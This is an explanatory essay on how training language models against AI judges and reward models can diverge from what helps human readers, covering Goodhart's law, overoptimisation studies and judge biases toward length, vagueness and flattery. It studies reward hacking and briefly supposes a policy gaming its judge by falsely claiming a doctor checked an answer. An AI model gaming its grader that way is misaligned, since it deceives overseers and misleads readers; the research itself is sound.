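# Whether optimising AI models for AI judges and other models makes their output less useful to human readers

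## What does it mean to train a model for one audience and use it for another?

Developers shape what a large language model writes by scoring samples of its output and adjusting the model to make high-scoring text more likely. In the early 2020s, those scores came indirectly from people the developers paid to compare outputs. Increasingly, they come from other language models and automatic checks. The people who use the text, such as patients, programmers and students, usually take no part in the scoring.

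One such reader is Judith Miller, a 76-year-old in Milwaukee described in KFF Health News' *An AI Assistant Can Interpret Those Lab Results for You*. Her routine blood work showed a raised carbon dioxide level and a low anion gap, which laboratories calculate from the balance of salts in the blood. Her doctor had written that the tests were fine overall. While she waited for a reply about the two odd values, she gave the results to Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, and asked what they meant. She said the answer gave her a clear understanding of the abnormalities, and she was not anxious during the wait.

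Her request is ordinary. A fifth of US adults use chatbots to help them understand lab results, according to Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a survey of 3,488 people in June 2026. *Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation*, a systematic review, found that patients frequently asked for a plain-language statement of whether a value was normal and what it meant.

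During training, grades on answers to other prompts shaped how Claude would answer Miller's. Nobody graded that answer before she read it. Companies' training methods differ in detail, but the published ones go through much the same stages.

### From web text to a score

Training starts with pretraining, in which developers train the model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes pretraining on more than 32 trillion tokens. At this point, the model continues whatever text it is given. After a question about anion gaps, it may produce an answer or more questions, since both follow questions on the web. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from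 following a user's instructions helpfully.

Post-training is everything done to a model after pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described the version that others copied. About 40 contractors, whom the company chose with a screening test, wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used an earlier form of the method, in which people picked the best of four answers, on the reasoning that someone who has already read the prompt may as well look at several answers.

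People cannot rank every output that a model produces during training, so the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, an old statistical rule for paired comparisons:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

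Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the response the rater chose, $y_l$ is the one the rater rejected, and $r$ is the score, or reward, that the reward model assigns to a response. The function $\sigma$ converts the difference between two rewards into the probability that a rater prefers one response to the other. This probability is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% for a response that leads by one point, and 88% for one that leads by two. Training adjusts the reward model to fit these probabilities to the recorded choices. Adding ten to every reward would not change any prediction, because only the differences matter. The rewards therefore predict which response a rater would pick, not how much it would help anyone.

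In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model under training (the policy) writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards whatever scored well. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \right]$$

The policy is $\pi$, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it produces response $y$ to prompt $x$. $D$ is the set of training prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over prompts from $D$ and the policy's responses to them. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage of training. The logarithm is positive when the policy is more likely than $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to produce a response, and its average is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly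 this movement is penalised. Ouyang and colleagues included the penalty to limit over-optimisation, which is training past the point where higher scores still come with better text. One variant of their method also mixed in some ordinary pretraining. But Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, set $\beta$ to zero by default because they saw no benefit from the penalty.

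No term in the objective stands for the reader. Anything Miller might need has to come in through $r$, or else survive from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

The method still succeeded, although success was again measured by what raters preferred. They preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they preferred even a version of InstructGPT with a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters.

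### Taking the rater out

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback uses the same training method but replaces the human comparisons with a language model's judgments. Some developers have the AI judge choose between two responses, while others have it score one response at a time, which takes less computing. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the judge read an instruction and a response, then gave the response a whole-number score from 0 to 9, following written rules about accuracy, helpfulness, harmlessness and precise instruction-following.

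A single number for a whole medical explanation is crude, and many developers now split it up with a rubric, a checklist for one particular prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compute the reward as

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

where $k$ is the number of items on the checklist, $w_j$ the weight of item $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if an LLM judge finds that the response meets the item and 0 if not. They gave essential items a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Suppose that a rubric for Miller's question had an essential item on possible causes of high carbon dioxide, an important one on when to call the doctor, and an optional one on defining "anion gap". An answer that covers the causes and the doctor but never defines the term scores 1.7 out of 2.0, or 0.85. For a reader who has never met the term, the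 loss could be a good deal larger than 15%. And clarity of wording earns nothing at all unless somebody wrote an item for it.

With only one item and an exact check in place of the judge, the formula becomes a verifiable reward, which is 1 if the final answer matches the known one or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. It is hard to get a wrong answer past such a check, but the check doesn't measure how the text reads. Miller's question has no answer key, so something has to judge the prose.

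In current practice, the judge may be the model being trained (the policy). *DeepSeek-V4* describes using rule-based checks for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, it replaces the conventional reward model with rubrics, and the policy acts as its own judge, with only a minimal set of human annotations. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy also researches and writes the rubrics.

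### Judge, rater and reader

Discussions of "human preferences" often fail to distinguish between AI judges, human raters and readers, who have different information and different decisions to make. The AI judge sees a prompt, a response and perhaps a rubric, and returns a score or a choice. The rater is a person with much the same material and the same task. Ouyang and colleagues asked their raters to infer what the user had wanted and to skip prompts where that was very unclear, and they acknowledged that raters could infer wrongly because they hadn't written the prompts. The reader has a purpose for the response, as Miller did when she had to decide whether to press her doctor for another test.

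There is a gap between judge and rater, and another between rater and reader. In the InstructGPT work, the first gap was visible but not large, given how much people differ. Reward models predicted the choices of raters whose choices they had not been trained on 69.6% of the time, while the raters who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, measured both gaps in one experiment. They had 126 people solve maths and trivia questions with the help of step-by-step plans from language models of the time, two plans to a question. Users voted for the plan that they expected to help more. They then worked through one of the two, which the software assigned at random, while it recorded whether they got the answer right and how long they took. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and six reward models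 also chose between the plans, and a GPT-4o agent tried to carry them out. Guessing would give 50% throughout:

| Signal | Agreement with users' votes (maths / trivia) | Agreement with which plan helped users more (maths / trivia) |
|---|---|---|
| Users' votes | – | 52.0% / 55.7% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 67.3% / 68.7% | 58.7% / 56.3% |
| Six reward models | 53.3–66.7% / 59.7–66.3% | 51.3–60.0% / 50.7–53.3% |
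| GPT-4o agent's own success | 55.3% / 49.0% | 57.3% / 62.7% |

The voters here were the users themselves, voting just before they started work, so conditions were about as favourable to rating as an experiment can make them. Their votes still picked the more helpful plan only slightly more often than chance. Individual taste doesn't explain this, since people did about equally well with plans they had voted for and plans they had voted against. On one trivia question about the director Andrew Stanton, they preferred a plan to look for the "biggest box office hit" over one to look for "major films". The preferred wording led several of them to the wrong page, which nobody could easily have predicted without trying the search.

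A judge that copied the users' votes perfectly would have scored 52.0% and 55.7% in the right-hand column, no better than GPT-4o, which copied them imperfectly. With only 300 questions, differences of a few points may be chance. Still, it does seem that making a judge agree more with raters need not make it better at picking the answers that help readers. The reward models' results were more mixed, since all six matched votes better than they matched help in trivia, but only two did in maths.

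The models in that experiment are old, but the same problem with ratings has since appeared in another field. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) compared emotional-support replies from chatbots with different personas. Annotation of specific behaviours showed differences between the replies, but lay people rated them about equally helpful and desirable. AI judges can also misjudge human readers. In *Enhancing Patient-Centric Communication* (2025), a language model simulated patients reading hospital discharge summaries and overestimated how well people understand the long ones. For one summary, 30% of the human respondents chose one of the two most difficult categories, but none of the simulated patients did.

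### What counts as useful

Researchers can measure some aspects of how useful a text is to its readers. They can quiz readers to test their understanding, check whether they go on to make correct decisions, time how long they take, and, once the outcome is known, ask whether they were satisfied. Improving one of these measures does not always improve the others.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them to name relevant conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The models, all from 2024, named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they worked alone. People who consulted those models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, worse than a control group that used whatever it would normally use at home. The models had mentioned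 a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the conversations, so people often saw correct information but didn't use it in their answers. The models' writing explains at most part of the gap, because in 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's opening message left out needed information.

A newer model did improve understanding slightly. In *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*, Alarifi, Luo and colleagues (2026) showed 803 people either a radiologist's report or a version simplified by ChatGPT 5.2. Those who read the simplified report scored 5.78 out of 7 on a quiz, compared with 5.61 for those who read the original. Anxiety was the same in both groups. But individuals who understood more were somewhat more anxious (a correlation of 0.18), so an answer written to calm readers may have to differ from one written to help them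 understand. The participants were well educated and the scan was not their own, so both effects are probably smaller than they would be for patients reading about their own scans.

Satisfaction is the easiest measure to collect and perhaps the easiest to misread. In Pew Research Center's survey, 47% of those who use chatbots for health called the information extremely or very helpful, and another 48% called it somewhat helpful, but a survey cannot measure whether they acted on it correctly. KFF Health News describes a Colorado study in which 108 of 118 patient responses indicated that ChatGPT's summaries had clarified a radiology report, although the summaries sometimes gave findings too much or too little weight.

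Miller's own case is hard to score. After four weeks and some further messages, her doctor repeated the blood work and added a test she had suggested. Everything came back normal, and she was relieved and felt better informed. The answer did well on understanding and satisfaction, as she reports them. It is less clear that the extra tests were a correct decision, because the doctor had called the results fine at the start. A two-line answer telling her to trust that message would have saved time and possibly a blood draw, but she might have liked it less.

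### Why developers use AI judges anyway

The most obvious reason to train a model with an AI judge instead of people is money. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small training run in which the AI judge cost about 12 dollars for 50 steps. The run's settings imply about 12,800 responses, so judging each one cost roughly a tenth of a cent. Balepur and colleagues spent 4,000 dollars on their user study, close to a dollar for each of its 4,388 recorded uses of a plan.

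Speed matters at least as much, because reinforcement learning needs scores for text that the model being trained has just written. Liu and colleagues trained for up to 1,200 steps in about 120 hours, or about six minutes a step. Each step produced at least a thousand new responses to grade, which no team of human raters could do in that time. The judging used as many machines as the training did. Human raters also disagree with one another and vary from one pool to the next, which *LLM-as-a-Judge / Autoraters*, a technical primer, lists among the reasons for automating the work. An AI judge can apply the same instructions to every response, but if it has a bias, it will apply that consistently too.

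Some texts are too specialised for most people to grade. A rater without medical training can tell whether an explanation of the anion gap reads smoothly, but not whether it is right. Expert-written rubrics are so scarce in medicine and science that Gunjal and colleagues had language models write theirs from reference answers.

Developers therefore optimise models for signals they can collect in large quantities. These seldom include what a reader later understood or decided. It is still unclear whether this makes models' writing less useful to human readers and, if so, how and by how much.

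## Why can a higher score come with worse text?

An AI judge's score is useful for training because, among ordinary outputs, text that scores higher is usually better. But training changes what the model ordinarily writes, and the link between score and quality may not hold for the new outputs. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

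Goodhart's law doesn't specify when the collapse comes or how bad it is. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that people had been lumping together: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Some only waste effort, while others can make the text worse.

### Four ways for score and quality to part

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose that a judge scores many explanations of Judith Miller's anion gap, and that each score $S$ is the explanation's real quality $Q$ plus a random error $\varepsilon$. The top-scoring explanation is probably good, but the judge has probably overrated it too, since luck helped it to the top. If quality and error are independent, follow bell curves and average zero, then the expected quality of an explanation with score $s$ is

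$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S=s] = s\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q)+\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)}$$

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If quality and error vary equally, half of any lead in score is real. A noisier judge delivers less, but expected quality never falls as the score rises. Noise of this sort makes optimisation disappointing rather than harmful.

An AI judge's scores can agree fairly well with reference scores overall and still be a poor guide to which response to a prompt is best. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated 0.47 with reference scores overall, but much of that agreement came from differences between prompts, some of which drew poor responses across the board. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation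 was only 0.27. Choosing the response GPT-5 scored highest captured 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have brought over a random one. Ties caused much of the shortfall, because GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores. In a separate test on pairs of responses, asking it directly which was better raised the captured share from 21% to 61%.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the policy towards outputs unlike those on which the judge was reliable. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give answer length as an example. If longer answers were better throughout a reward model's training data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher, however long they get. They had seen optimised policies write very long answers where short ones would have been better.

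*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example in which a model produces a good answer 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time, and a strange one 2% of the time. The answers' true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. The reward combines acceptability with a spurious feature that the strange answer has, giving scores of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. A developer who checked a handful of outputs would probably conclude that the reward works, because it ranks the two common answers correctly.

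With best-of-n sampling, more selection can make the output worse even when the reward model stays the same. A single answer from this model has an average acceptability of 0.74. Keeping the highest-scoring of four answers raises the average to 0.84, because the good answer usually beats the mediocre one. Keeping the highest-scoring of 100 lowers it to 0.47, because the strange answer appears in 87% of batches and always scores highest when it does. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of rational agents, calls extremal Goodhart harder to anticipate than the regressional kind because behaviour can change sharply with little warning.

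Causal Goodhart can occur without strange outputs. Good explanations of a lab result often quote the laboratory's reference range, because writers who understand the test know to include it. A judge could learn from such examples to reward reference ranges, and a model trained on that judge's scores can then add the range without explaining the result any better. The writers' understanding produced both the range and the quality of the explanation, so adding the range alone gives the reader more to read.

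The adversarial variant requires another agent that has its own goals, knows what the measure is and uses that knowledge to pursue them. For example, a policy that had worked out that an LLM judge would grade its answer might add a sentence claiming that a doctor had checked it. Gao and colleagues did not expect to see this kind of behaviour in 2022 because their models were too weak, and they warned that their results might not hold for more capable models.

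### The rise and fall of real quality

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to measure how far they could optimise a policy for a reward model's score before quality fell. To avoid paying for human ratings, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, taken from the InstructGPT work, as the "gold" model in place of human raters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold model's score.

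They measured the amount of optimisation by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and its starting point. For best-of-n this depends only on the number of candidates, since the KL divergence is $\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$, with a natural logarithm. The small models' scores kept climbing as $d$ grew. The gold score rose and then fell, following one curve for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

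$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

$R$ is the improvement in the gold score over the starting policy, in standard deviations of that score. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from fitting the curves to data separately for each method, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty weight in the training objective. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly it later declines. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to extremal Goodhart. They chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

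Invented constants give a feel for the shape. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the best-of-n curve gives:

| Candidates | $d$ | Improvement in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.49 |
| about 1,400 | 2.50 | 0.63 (the peak) |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.58 |
| about 200 billion | 5.00 | 0 |

Sampling sixteen candidates gives nearly four fifths of the maximum improvement. Going past 1,400 lowers quality, but so slowly that returning to the starting level would take an impractical number of samples. With constants like these, best-of-n would be a fairly safe way to use an imperfect judge.

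Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit, since every step changes the policy that the previous step produced. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Their curve for reinforcement learning peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and bends down more gently than the curve for best-of-n. Reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so a given $d$ doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation under both methods. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, which delayed the decline. Below about 2,000 comparisons, more training data barely helped. Penalising KL divergence had much the same effect as stopping the training early.

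The experiment is limited because its gold model is itself an AI judge, so the curves show one AI judge's scores diverging from another's. Gao and colleagues noted that their setup did not cover the further gap between the labels and what people want. The benefit to readers could peak earlier or later than the gold score did.

Later work has found the same general shape. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, when GPT-4 judges quality. Liu and colleagues have since repeated the design with LLM judges. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proved that for a broad family of selection methods, true quality either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once, which makes the single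 hump in Gao's data less likely to be a coincidence.

What Gao and colleagues could not pin down was how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived an upper limit on the improvement that any policy can make:

$$\text{improvement} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the KL divergence the policy is allowed, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ is the spread of quality among responses, and $p$ is the fraction of responses relevant to a given prompt. The second term comes from counting the relevant responses. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt. The policy can do no better than pick the best of those, and the best of $N$ draws from a bell curve is at most about $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations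 above the average. Going from a thousand relevant responses to a million raises this limit only from 3.7 to 5.3 standard deviations.

The prediction was tested with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Peak quality grew closely in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, although a plain $\log M$ fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. If the law holds in real training, a developer who collects ten times as much preference data gains only a little more room to optimise, and a policy that moves further than the data supports increasingly exploits the judge's errors. The test used best-of-n and a mathematical approximation of reinforcement learning, so the law still needs to be checked on policies that have actually been trained.

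### Qualities that the score leaves out

A score can do harm through what it omits, even if it measures everything it covers without error. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled a person who cares about several qualities and a machine whose objective includes only some of them. Resources in the model are limited, so once they are fully used, more of one quality requires less of another.

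Their first theorem is that if optimisation settles at some point, every omitted quality is at its minimum there. The proof is short. If any resources were still going into an omitted quality, the machine could move them to a measured one and score higher, so it wouldn't have finished optimising.

In an invented example, a policy divides one unit of effort between the clarity, $c$, and apparent rigour, $r$, of its text, so that $c + r = 1$. The judge scores only $r$. The reader gets a value of $c \cdot r$, because a clear explanation with no substance is as useless as a rigorous one that nobody can follow.

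| Apparent rigour $r$ (the judge's score) | Clarity $c$ | Value to the reader $c \cdot r$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

Training on this judge makes the text more useful to the reader up to the even split. Much early preference training may have worked this way, with policies that started out producing text with little substance. Past the even split, the text becomes less useful while the score keeps rising, so the score doesn't show where the decline begins.

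This result depends a good deal on the choice of $c \cdot r$ for the reader's value. If the value were $c + r$, it would stay at 1 however the policy divided its effort, and training would neither help nor harm the reader. Training does harm under $c \cdot r$ because neither quality can replace the other. The result also requires the two qualities to compete for something, as they do in a text of fixed length, where a sentence defining "anion gap" takes the place of a sentence about causes. If a policy could become clearer without losing rigour, the theorem would not apply, although the score would not reward the policy for becoming clearer.

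The total effort available to a model also matters, which complicates any comparison between old and new models. A stronger model might have 1.5 units of effort, and training might push it to put 1.2 into rigour and 0.3 into clarity. The reader would then get 0.36, which is more than the weaker model could have delivered with any split but less than the 0.56 from an even split. Readers could therefore find each new model more useful than the last even while optimisation for the judge was taking away a good part of the improvement.

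Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends posts and videos. Its objective covers advertising revenue and the quality of engagement but leaves out diversity and the well-being of the community. As the system optimises this objective, total value rises at first and then falls, and the same happens whichever two of the four qualities the designers choose to measure. The paper's second theorem gives the exact conditions under which the eventual loss has no limit. In plain terms, even an extreme amount of one quality must not make up for the collapse of another, and the omitted quality must be able to fall far enough. Text probably does not meet the last condition, because a reader can always stop reading. However, a reader who acts on a misunderstanding may end up worse off than one who read nothing.

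In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that workers on incentive pay shift their effort towards the tasks an employer can measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies this result to AI.

A score can omit a quality without harming readers, however. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that even a single number can rank outputs perfectly for some tasks. Harm occurs only when the score omits or misvalues information and the optimiser can exploit that. A judge that ignored clarity would do readers no harm if the clearest answers also scored highest and continued to do so throughout training.

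### When harm need not follow

The simplest safeguard is a judge whose largest errors are small. A small average error is not enough, as the three-answer example showed, because optimisation favours the outputs that the judge gets most wrong. For best-of-n, *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives a bound on the possible loss that grows with the reward model's largest error. Developers usually check a judge by measuring its agreement with raters on a sample of typical outputs, which reveals little about its largest error.

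The distribution of the errors matters as well as their size. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, again wrote the score as quality plus error and asked how often very large errors occur. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, and light-tailed otherwise. With heavy tails, a policy can earn a very high average score from a few hugely overrated outputs. If the judge overrates one output in 100,000 by a million points, the average rises by ten points, but the policy barely moves from its starting point and the other 99,999 outputs are no better. Such a change adds little to a KL penalty, although *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that a penalty which weighs rare, large shifts more heavily can limit it.

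However, Kwa and colleagues proved that over-optimisation does not occur when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. If quality has no upper limit, it then rises without limit as the developer relaxes the penalty.

They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found little sign of them. One model's scores for 16,000 chatbot outputs looked close to a bell curve, and a search for token sequences with extremely high scores found none worth exploiting. These models were small by current standards, but many newer scores have a fixed maximum anyway. A rubric score like the one Gunjal and colleagues use cannot exceed 1, and a judge that marks from 0 to 9 cannot overrate anything by more than 9. Heavy tails are therefore probably not the main worry when AI judges grade prose.

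Limiting the optimisation also helps, since all the rising-and-falling curves start by rising. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calls this Goldilocks' Law. It proves that however little information about people's real preferences goes into a proxy, some proxy with that much information will improve on the starting point if optimised by some moderate amount, provided that some of the equally promising starting policies are in fact better than others. Under the paper's assumptions, unlimited optimisation of a proxy with so little information ends in disaster, but those assumptions fit highly capable agents in complicated environments better than they fit a model explaining blood tests. The theorem shows that a good stopping point exists but doesn't locate it, and a developer can't find it from the proxy score alone.

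The remaining assumption, that errors are independent of quality, is the weakest part of the reassuring results. If the reward models had light-tailed errors unrelated to quality, Gao's gold scores should have kept rising, but they fell. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depended on quality, meaning that whatever earned undeserved points also made the text worse.

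Even a slight dependence between the judge's errors and the text's quality can undo the guarantee. In a counterexample adapted from theirs, quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The judge is exactly right about every text more than one standard deviation above or below average. On the mediocre texts in between, its errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 2. A text that deserves a score of 8 or more comes up less than once in $10^{15}$ samples, while a mediocre text that gets such a score by mistake comes up about once in 27,000. Almost every text with a very high score is therefore mediocre, and selecting for even higher scores cannot raise quality above the middle band.

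El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguished a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, then dropped the assumption that error and quality are independent. In one of their cases, where the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest when quality is low, optimisation drives quality all the way down to its minimum. When both follow bell curves, the expected quality of texts that score above a high threshold $s$ is approximately

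$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S>s] \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)+\mathrm{Cov}(Q,\varepsilon)}{\mathrm{Var}(S)}\; s$$

where Cov is the covariance, which is negative if the judge tends to overrate worse texts. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that if quality varies more than the error does, the fraction is always positive and optimisation goes on helping. They call this the benign case, because the score stops distinguishing well between the top texts and yet quality still rises. A judge that cannot separate two excellent answers is thus not evidence of harm.

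The fraction can turn negative once the error varies more than quality. If quality has a variance of 1, the error a variance of 4, and their covariance is −1.5, each extra point of score comes with a quarter of a point less quality. This can happen without a heavy tail if the judge overrates a feature, such as apparent rigour, that varies a lot between texts and tends to make them worse for readers.

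## What do AI judges reward that readers do not?

Researchers test what an AI judge overrates by changing one thing about an answer and checking whether the judge's verdict changes. They don't train any models, so the results describe the judge's existing preferences. Having people choose between the same two versions shows whether they share those preferences.

Researchers suspected early on that AI judges reward length. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) found that length correlated with preference in the data used to train reward models. This is little evidence that length itself was preferred, because longer answers often cover more. Separating the two requires comparing versions of an answer that have the same content but different lengths.

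### One feature at a time

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, made such pairs for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and flattery. They used 100 questions per feature. For length, lists and jargon, the questions came from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares chatbots. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote its answer to add the feature, then rewrote that version to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites instead of using the original answer, because any other habits GPT-4o has when rewriting should show up in both.

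One of the paper's examples is about the benefits of exercise. In the plain version, exercise "helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight". In the jargon version, physical activity "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis" and "promotes adipocyte lipolysis".

Four open reward models, all trained on the same preference data, and three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose between the versions. For four of the features, three online workers also judged each pair, and the majority decided. The vagueness questions needed expertise in language technology research, so three of the researchers judged those pairs themselves.

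| Feature added | How often reward models chose the version with it | How often people did |
|---|---|---|
| Lists | 89.5% | about as often |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Flattery | slightly less often than people | about 50% |

People rejected the longer version about two times out of three, while the reward models usually chose it. The reward models showed little preference either way on jargon, choosing the jargon version slightly less than half the time, but people rejected it four times out of five. On both jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs, which is about as accurate as tossing a coin. Averaged over all five features, they disagreed on 39.4% of pairs.

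The LLM judges differed from people most on length and vagueness. They also chose the flattering version roughly 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. However, human ratings can also teach a model to flatter.

The rewriting did not always change only one feature. For example, the longer version of one answer about exercise also includes a recommended 30 minutes a day and a mention of cortisol, so it contains more information and harder words. In the paper's example of vagueness, the vague answer lists eight points with headings while the specific one is ordinary prose, so some of the apparent preference for vagueness may be a preference for lists. The researchers who judged the vagueness pairs also knew what the experiment was about, which online workers presumably did not.

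### How jargon gets into the score

To see where these preferences came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one response in a pair used a list, the annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, 54.4% of the time.

The figure for jargon seems to contradict the experiment, in which people chose the jargon version only 20.9% of the time. A likely explanation is that people who know a subject use its terms, so in ordinary data the response with jargon is often the better-informed one. The experiment held the content fixed, so the jargon version was no better informed. This is causal Goodhart, as with the reference ranges in explanations of lab results. A reward model can't easily distinguish, from the training data, annotators' preference for the terms from their preference for the knowledge behind them.

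The reward models also favoured the five features more than people did. On the experimental pairs, the features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model.

The researchers supplied the missing comparisons by taking training pairs in which neither response had the feature and having GPT-4o add it to the rejected response. They then trained the reward models further on the altered pairs. When they did this for length, jargon and vagueness together, with 500 new pairs for each, the reward models went from preferring the response with jargon 47.5% of the time to just over 23%, close to the human figure. Their preference for the longer response fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, and for the vague one from about 61% to 38.5%. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, dropped by only about 0.9%. Such preferences are therefore fairly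 easy to reduce once somebody has identified the feature, but the method does nothing about features nobody has thought to look for.

It also trains the reward model to treat the feature as always bad. When the researchers corrected each feature separately, average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, mostly because of improvements on vagueness and jargon. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% over lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% over flattery. With 100 pairs, rises of that size could be chance, but a rise for lists is expected because the reward models had already favoured lists about as much as people did, so training them to favour lists less could only increase the disagreement.

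### Features that help some readers

The main objection to this kind of research is that some of these features help some readers. Someone following a recipe, for example, probably does want a list. A judge's preference is therefore a bias only if readers gain less from the text it prefers. Bharadwaj and colleagues include list formatting among their five biases, yet by their own measure the reward models' preference for lists was close to correct.

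Whether jargon helps depends on who is reading. The instruction to GPT-4o for adding jargon specified "a technically proficient audience", and the one for removing it mentioned non-experts. The judges' instructions named no audience. A cardiologist might reasonably prefer the version that Judith Miller would reject. For everyday questions from the public, the plain version was usually the right choice, and the reward models did not account for this. Failing to penalise jargon might cause no trouble in a tool for specialists.

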